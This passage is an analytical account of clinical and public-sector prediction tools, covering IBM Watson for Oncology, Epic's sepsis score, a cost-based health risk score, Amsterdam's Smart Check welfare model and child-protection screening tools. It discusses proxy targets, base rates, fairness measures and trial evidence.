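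The fullest account of how Watson chose the colours is *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, published in Scientific American. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment Watson should recommend. Watson searched the medical literature only for articles to show alongside that advice.

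STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers prepare the system for bladder cancer. They had to choose a colour for removing the bladder when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said the operation seldom cured such patients, and another doctor pointed out that not every decision had a trial to support it, but they still had to choose. The doctors later reinforced the training with real cases from their hospital, but Watson learned which treatments they preferred rather than which patients lived longer.

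STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018) describes internal IBM documents that attributed Watson's bad advice to training on a small number of invented patients and reliance on a few specialists for each cancer. In one case, according to Gizmodo, Watson suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a man with severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that such advice came from system testing and that no real patient had received it (Advisory Board, 2018), so the case is evidence of poor training but not of harm to patients.

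### Why hospitals found Watson hard to use

Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson products. Linking the system to their medical records cost extra, and without a link someone had to type in each patient's details. At one Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week doing this. When STAT's reporters visited, Watson recommended a chemotherapy treatment that the doctors had already chosen.

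MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build its own adviser with Watson, and spent more than three years and $60 million before giving up. The project faced allegations of mismanagement, but its leader, Lynda Chin, also described technical problems. Watson had trouble with the acronyms, shorthand and mistakes in doctors' notes. She also thought even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which small groups responded to which treatments. Language models have since become much better at reading notes, but they don't increase the number of patients whose treatment has been recorded.

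Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often its recommendations agreed with those of local doctors. The rate was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries, but only about 33% in an unpublished Danish study, and the Danish hospital decided not to buy Watson. Agreement rates don't measure whether Watson's recommendations or the doctors' were correct. Because Watson was trained on the preferences of one American hospital, these studies mostly measured how similar local practice was to that hospital's. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often.

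Some hospitals added their own guidelines to Watson, but doctors in Thailand saw little point in having it repeat their own advice. Other doctors couldn't follow its reasoning. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, sometimes saw Watson recommend a drug for patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, though the drug is normally used after it has. To support this, it showed a study of patients whose cancer had spread.

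Watson's advice also went out of date. In one week, new research changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer, but the trainers had to add new literature and cases before Watson's advice reflected the change. In this kind of distribution shift, the right answer changes for patients who look the same as before.

Watson may have been most useful where there were no specialists. A hospital in Mongolia without any cancer doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients probably got better advice than a general doctor could have given them, although the manager who told STAT about this worked for the hospital's majority owner. But without specialists, the hospital was also the least able to notice a dangerous mistake in Watson's advice.

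By September 2017, IBM had published no scientific paper on how Watson for Oncology affected doctors and patients, and no outside group had run a trial, so it is impossible to say whether patients did better or worse. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the system covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products. In 2021, Lohr found that IBM had settled for much more modest aims, and Analytics Insight's *IBM explores sale of IBM Watson Health* described the health business as a failed "moonshot". In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell that business's data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

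### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals want early warning of it.

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is in more than half of American hospitals, sells a sepsis risk score that updates every 15 minutes. Epic developed and tested the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so tossing a coin would give 50%.

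Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the score against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of only 63%. The alert threshold they tested gave these results:

| | Number of stays |
|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Score raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert was right | 843 |
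| Score missed the sepsis | 1,709 |
| Alert was right and the patient had not received timely antibiotics | 183 |

About 12% of the alerts were right. The alerts that matter most are for patients with sepsis whose treatment is late, because a warning adds little if doctors are already treating the patient. Only about one alert in 38 was of this kind.

Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospital bills, which departments and hospitals fill in differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Epic used a doctor's order as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the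 illness, but doctors sometimes miss sepsis.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults tested how much the score depended on doctors. The score's AUC was 62% when the researchers used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so the score was barely better than a coin toss until a doctor was already suspicious. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) says that data reflecting those suspicions can make a score look accurate but may arrive too late to help. The skin-cancer program had the same fault, because it relied on doctors' ink marks.

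Epic responded that hospitals with other ways of working had published evidence of benefits to patients. The score's performance does vary between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that researchers compared more than 800,000 encounters and found that the score did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

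### Why the same alert means different things

A system's warnings can become less trustworthy in a new hospital even if it detects the illness as well as before. Suppose it has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning it gives no warning for 90% of the others. The table shows what happens with 1,000 patients in two hospitals.

| | 10% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
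|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of the ill) | 80 | 16 |
| Other patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of the others) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

A nurse in the first hospital has good reason to hurry to the bedside. In the second, six alerts out of seven are false, and she may start to ignore them. If q is the share of patients who are ill, the general rule is:

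share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × q) / (sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q))

Sensitivity and specificity also vary between real hospitals, although the calculation assumes they stay the same. In a 2026 study of four health systems, 20% of the score's alerts were correct at the system with the least sepsis (2.2% of encounters), compared with 13% at the University of Michigan, where the sepsis rate was 5.9%. The difference arose because the score raised far fewer false alarms among the first system's patients, who were generally less complicated. A hospital therefore can't predict how well a score will perform from its sepsis rate alone.

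### The second version

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of the model that Epic released in 2022 on 227,091 encounters. This version uses a more flexible formula and can be trained on each hospital's own past records. The study compared it with the earlier version at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

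| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at all four. When the researchers compared it with the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, it kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 80% to 90%. In the cases it caught, it typically gave 1.4 to 7.1 hours' warning before that sign. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of what was wrong with the first version, but as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original.

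The four hospital systems needed very different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The score was also unreliable in the first hour for patients without a blood count, and the study left out those who developed sepsis during that time, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

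The alerts were live during the study, so they could have affected the records used to judge them. Patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that led a doctor to do both could make it more likely that the alert would be counted as correct. The definition also left out any patient whose sepsis everyone missed. The alerts' effect on diagnoses is less of a worry here, because sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions.

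A hospital can run a score silently, so that nobody sees its predictions and they don't influence doctors. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They evaluated the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, using the threshold for each definition that best balanced missed cases and false alarms.

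| Main use of the definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical research | 2.9% | 89% | 11.4% |
| Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 94% | 6.8% |
| Public health statistics | 2.0% | 85% | 5.9% |

The sepsis definition used for quality reports gives the best AUC but a low share of correct alerts, because so few patients meet it. Experts haven't agreed on a single definition of sepsis, even though it seems a more clear-cut problem than a dispute over a care home.

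The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. A patient who stays for three days gets almost 300 scores. Researchers usually take the highest one and check whether it would have triggered an alert before the sepsis began, but a doctor has to decide what to do each time an alert appears. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues compared counting by patient with counting by prediction on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Counting by patient gave an AUC of 86% and about six false alerts for every true one, while counting by prediction gave an AUC of 62% and about 24 false alerts.

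Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to protect staff from overload. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 53%, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. They used Epic's general version, without local training. In the four-system study, each site had trained the score on its own patients, and counting by prediction still gave an AUC of 75% to 85% for sepsis within the next 12 hours. Local training may explain much of that difference, though the two studies also counted differently.

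### Evidence that patients benefited

Researchers have published thousands of sepsis models, but few studies have found that one helped patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting better outcomes with Epic's sepsis score. John Cull and colleagues found that patients' odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital system introduced an alert than before.

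That would be a remarkable benefit, but a change in record-keeping could produce the same figure. Suppose a hospital records 500 sepsis cases in a year and 100 of those patients die. It then introduces an alert, and staff now watching for sepsis also record 300 milder cases, in which every patient recovers. The alert has saved nobody, since 100 patients still die, but the death rate has fallen from 20% to 12.5%, and the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) have fallen by 43%. Cull's team identified patients from billing codes, so Dutta and colleagues consider this kind of error a serious possibility.

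Another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has stronger prospective results. In a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, Roy Adams and colleagues followed about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals that used it. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no clinician confirmed it in that time, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

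TREWS's reported accuracy has generally been higher than that of even Epic's second version, according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study. Unlike Epic's first score, TREWS also asked clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they agreed. This resembles Penda, where the tool helped more once clinicians engaged with its warnings. The TREWS result is strong evidence that a prompt response to an alert goes with better survival, but weaker evidence of how many lives the software saved, because nobody assigned the quick responses at random. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards or when sepsis is easier to recognize, and those patients might have done better anyway.

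### Cost in place of need

A score can predict its target accurately and still harm patients if the target is wrong. Many American health systems use commercial scores to find people with complex illnesses who should get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

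The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Sicker patients generally cost more to treat, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because access to care is unequal.

Suppose two patients have the same diabetes and kidney disease. One sees several specialists, and the care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, can't easily take time off work, and receives $7,000 of care. A score that ranks patients by predicted cost will put the first ahead in the queue for help, even if it predicts both bills perfectly, although the second may need help more.

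Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Reducing the bias did not require a more powerful algorithm. Changing what the score predicted, so that it no longer relied on cost alone, reduced the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

The researchers found this bias by comparing the score with other evidence of illness in the records. Changing only the name on a patient's record would probably not have revealed it. The evidence of illness is itself incomplete, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases. A hospital also has to decide whether extra help should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most, who may be different people.

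## Risk scores in welfare and child protection

A hospital that scores patients on the wrong target gives extra help to the wrong people. A welfare office or child-protection agency that makes the same mistake may send investigators to the homes of people with high scores. Those people and the agency often disagree about whether the visit is a good idea, so the agency has to deal with disputed values as well as the missing facts and late feedback that hospitals face.

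The scores described here come from formulas fitted to past records, not from language models. An agency that used a language model instead would still have to choose what to predict and how many people to flag.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In 2019, the public learned that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the several years the city spent on a system called Smart Check.

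When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. The investigator may demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall, or visit the home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial review, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

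The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal a person's ethnic group. They also chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether an application the model flagged needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

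Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it had no results for people whom nobody had investigated, the same gap as in Hogarth and colleagues' hiring example. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were also partly a matter of opinion. If investigators had been harsher on one group, the model would probably learn to be harsher too.

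### The welfare recipients' objections

In late 2021, the project team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council told the city to stop it.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. Members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch so few irregularities, since they estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

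The team removed age and some other variables, and carried on. This technical change could address the complaint about age, but no technical change could resolve the complaint about proportionality, because even an unbiased model would process every applicant's data.

### The bias test, the correction and the pilot

In May 2022, the city tested the first version on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

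To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and a bad application. When the team tested the new version, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

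Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women, for example, worse off. Lighthouse Reports did not test the results for migrant women, but it found that full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged and that the reweighting widened the gap.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The reporters found that it flagged more people than before, although the aim was to flag fewer, and that it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

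The account from openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, though the test for bias was inconclusive. The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. Without that comparison, it would be hard to say whether the model or the caseworkers did better.

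A plausible explanation for the extra flags is that more than half of the cases the model learned from deserved investigation, while far fewer ordinary applicants do. This is a form of distribution shift. The model sent an application for investigation if it scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved the problem.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. The gap is 22 people, or 22%, but chance alone typically moves the gap between two such counts by about 15 people. The result would be weak evidence that the model was biased against women, and even weaker evidence that it was fair, which the city had set out to show.

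Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed with him the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, rightly objects that going back to them was also a decision. The city has postponed its promised report on human bias several times, and its executive had agreed in October 2023 that bias is at least as hard to detect in people's decisions as in an algorithm's.

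### Why one model can be fair and unfair

Amsterdam's officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they tried to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports compared this measure with three others for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
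| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch, so by that measure the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

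Conflicts like this are partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group whose applications really need investigating. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, and FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of true cases that the model misses. The false-positive rate, which is the share of blameless people whom the model flags, follows from these three:

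false-positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose a model is used on two groups of 2,000 people each. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags are true cases (its positive predictive value, or PPV), and it misses 30% of true cases (its false negative rate, or FNR).

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 400 |
| True cases flagged (70%) | 700 | 280 |
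| Wrong flags (one for every four right ones) | 175 | 70 |
| Blameless people | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model catches the same share of true cases in both. Yet a blameless person in the group with the higher base rate is four times as likely to be investigated. The city could reduce that risk by requiring a higher score to flag people in that group, but the model would then miss more of the group's true cases, and people with the same score would be treated differently. As long as the base rates differ and some flags are wrong, the two groups cannot have the same share of correct flags, the same share of true cases caught and the same share of blameless people flagged.

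A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. If 95% of the flags in the example were right, the false-positive rates would be 3.7% and 0.9%. Lighthouse Reports is therefore slightly too pessimistic when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. Somebody still has to choose between fairness measures, but greater accuracy makes the trade-off smaller.

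The formula also doesn't test whether the base rates are accurate. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in its comparison were labelled as deserving investigation. Those labels came from human judgement, so the difference may partly reflect how investigators treated the two groups. If so, a model could satisfy the formula and still reproduce the investigators' prejudice.

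### A score for calls about children

American child-protection agencies receive reports on about a tenth of the country's children each year and cannot visit every family. Workers often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. A mistake can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong or leave a child in danger.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. It uses past records to predict whether the county's child protection agency will remove a child from home within two years of a call, and converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. The worker screening the call considers the score together with the caller's allegation. For the highest scores, the county made investigation the default, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

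A 2019 county report put the tool's AUC at 0.72, according to *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Random guessing would score 0.5, so the tool is useful but leaves plenty of room for error, as one would expect from the results of the Fragile Families Challenge.

Removal is only a proxy for serious harm, and it depends on the agency's own decisions. If the agency has been too quick to take children from certain families, an accurate model will predict that the agency will do so again. The cost-based hospital score had a similar fault.

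Researchers disagree about how the tool affects racial disparities. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of Allegheny's decisions. They calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children, and that workers had reduced it to 9%. County officials called the calculation hypothetical, since workers could always override the tool. Grimon and Mills cite two other evaluations, one co-written by the tool's developers, in which racial disparities fell once workers had access to a score, though the effects on children's welfare were less clear.

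These findings are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Cheng and Stapleton's team compared the decisions of workers who had the score with those the score alone would have produced. The other evaluations compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't. A biased score may still reduce disparities if the workers were more biased without it and can recognise some of its mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found some evidence in 2020 that they can. When a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to display incorrect scores, workers were less likely to follow those than correct ones.

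Agencies have drawn opposite conclusions from this debate. Oregon dropped its AI tool for child-abuse cases in 2022. By February 2026, when Grimon and Mills revised their paper, the Allegheny tool's developers had built similar tools for two Colorado counties, and one of these had undergone a much stronger test.

### A trial that measured children's injuries

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers there meet every weekday morning to discuss the latest reports, and they send an investigator to about 30% of families.

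The trial changed one step of the meeting. After someone had read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. The screen showed each child's score only if the family was in the algorithm group, and otherwise the discussion continued as usual. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group. The teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

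As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. Most of its predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation, because the text of the calls never reached the state's servers. The team knew the allegation, which was the most important fact in the case, and the tool summarised a history that would have taken them time to look up.

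This division of labour matters when a family's history and the new report differ in seriousness. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet state law requires an investigation. A child from a family with a long history might get a high score even though the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. The workers practised on examples like these before the trial.

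Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have, to find out what happened to the children.

| | Result when workers could see the score |
|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injuries | 21% lower |
| Combined index of harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046) |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 60% fewer |
| Share of families investigated | No overall change |

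The index combines six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with abuse or neglect, such as injuries, self-harm and emergencies that ordinary care might have prevented. The improvement of 0.05 standard deviations is small partly because most children in the trial were never going to suffer serious harm. Even children whom the agency removed from home during the trial scored only 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest, a difference about nine times the improvement.

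The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The p-value of 0.046 is barely below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The large fall in the worst 1% looks more impressive, but Grimon and Mills had not announced that comparison in advance. Hospital visits are also only a proxy for harm, since many injuries are never treated in a hospital. The researchers registered the trial beforehand, but it belongs to a research programme led partly by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team developed the tool. An independent replication in a county with a different population would be very valuable.

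### How the score changed workers' decisions

Workers investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, without simply following the scores. They did not investigate more children with high scores, which would have been the most obvious explanation for the improvement.

The teams' notes suggest that when workers had the score, they paid more attention to things it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. Most of the benefit came from complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history.

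Access to the score also reduced a racial disparity in investigations. Workers without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for differences in risk. When workers could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no increase in harm. But Black children made up less than 4% of the sample, or about 170 children, so the trial could easily have missed a small increase. The estimated gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups also halved, though the changes were not statistically significant.

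Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done. This estimate is less certain than the main results, because the law did not allow the trial to include a group of families whose cases the algorithm alone decided. It still contrasts with Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots, in which people did much worse than the models they were using. The social workers had training, colleagues to argue with, and information that the tool lacked.

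### Accuracy, benefit and the choice of goal

An agency can predict a child's risk accurately and still not know whether acting on the prediction will help. The Colorado score had an AUC of 0.76, and children with higher scores later suffered more harm. But the child at greatest risk is not always the one a visit would help most. For example, a social worker may already visit a family with a score of 19 every week, while a parent in a family with a score of 9 may have a violent new boyfriend. A visit might help the second family much more than the first. The workers in the trial may have succeeded because they considered how much a visit would help, which the tool did not measure.

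Amsterdam never got as far as testing whether Smart Check helped applicants. Its pilot had goals for detection, false positives, bias and transparency, but none for the debts that Smart Check was supposed to prevent. Even if every flag had been correct, the city would still have needed to find out whether being investigated left applicants better off.

A trial can measure benefit only after someone has decided what counts as a benefit. Nearly everyone wants fewer children to be injured, but people disagree about how much intrusion into family life that goal justifies. Catching incorrect welfare applications is a more contentious goal. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) gives lawyers, officials and judges arguments for challenging governments' use of risk profiling in high-risk areas. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*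 (Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site) that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. She finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using such algorithms altogether.

Amsterdam's elected councillors had little chance to debate these questions before the pilot. They first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years and already chosen a measure of fairness. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker said the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote. That October, the executive wrote to the city's auditors, promising to approve high-risk algorithms itself and to discuss with the council how far it could exclude bias (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

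The people whom Smart Check would have screened had even less power, because the Participation Council could only advise. The city abolished the council in February 2024, saying it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) gives a newer advisory council at most twelve seats and reserves at least six of them for welfare clients or their representatives.

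De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply for it. Such a system would also make mistakes, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary offer of help rather than a search through someone's bank statements.
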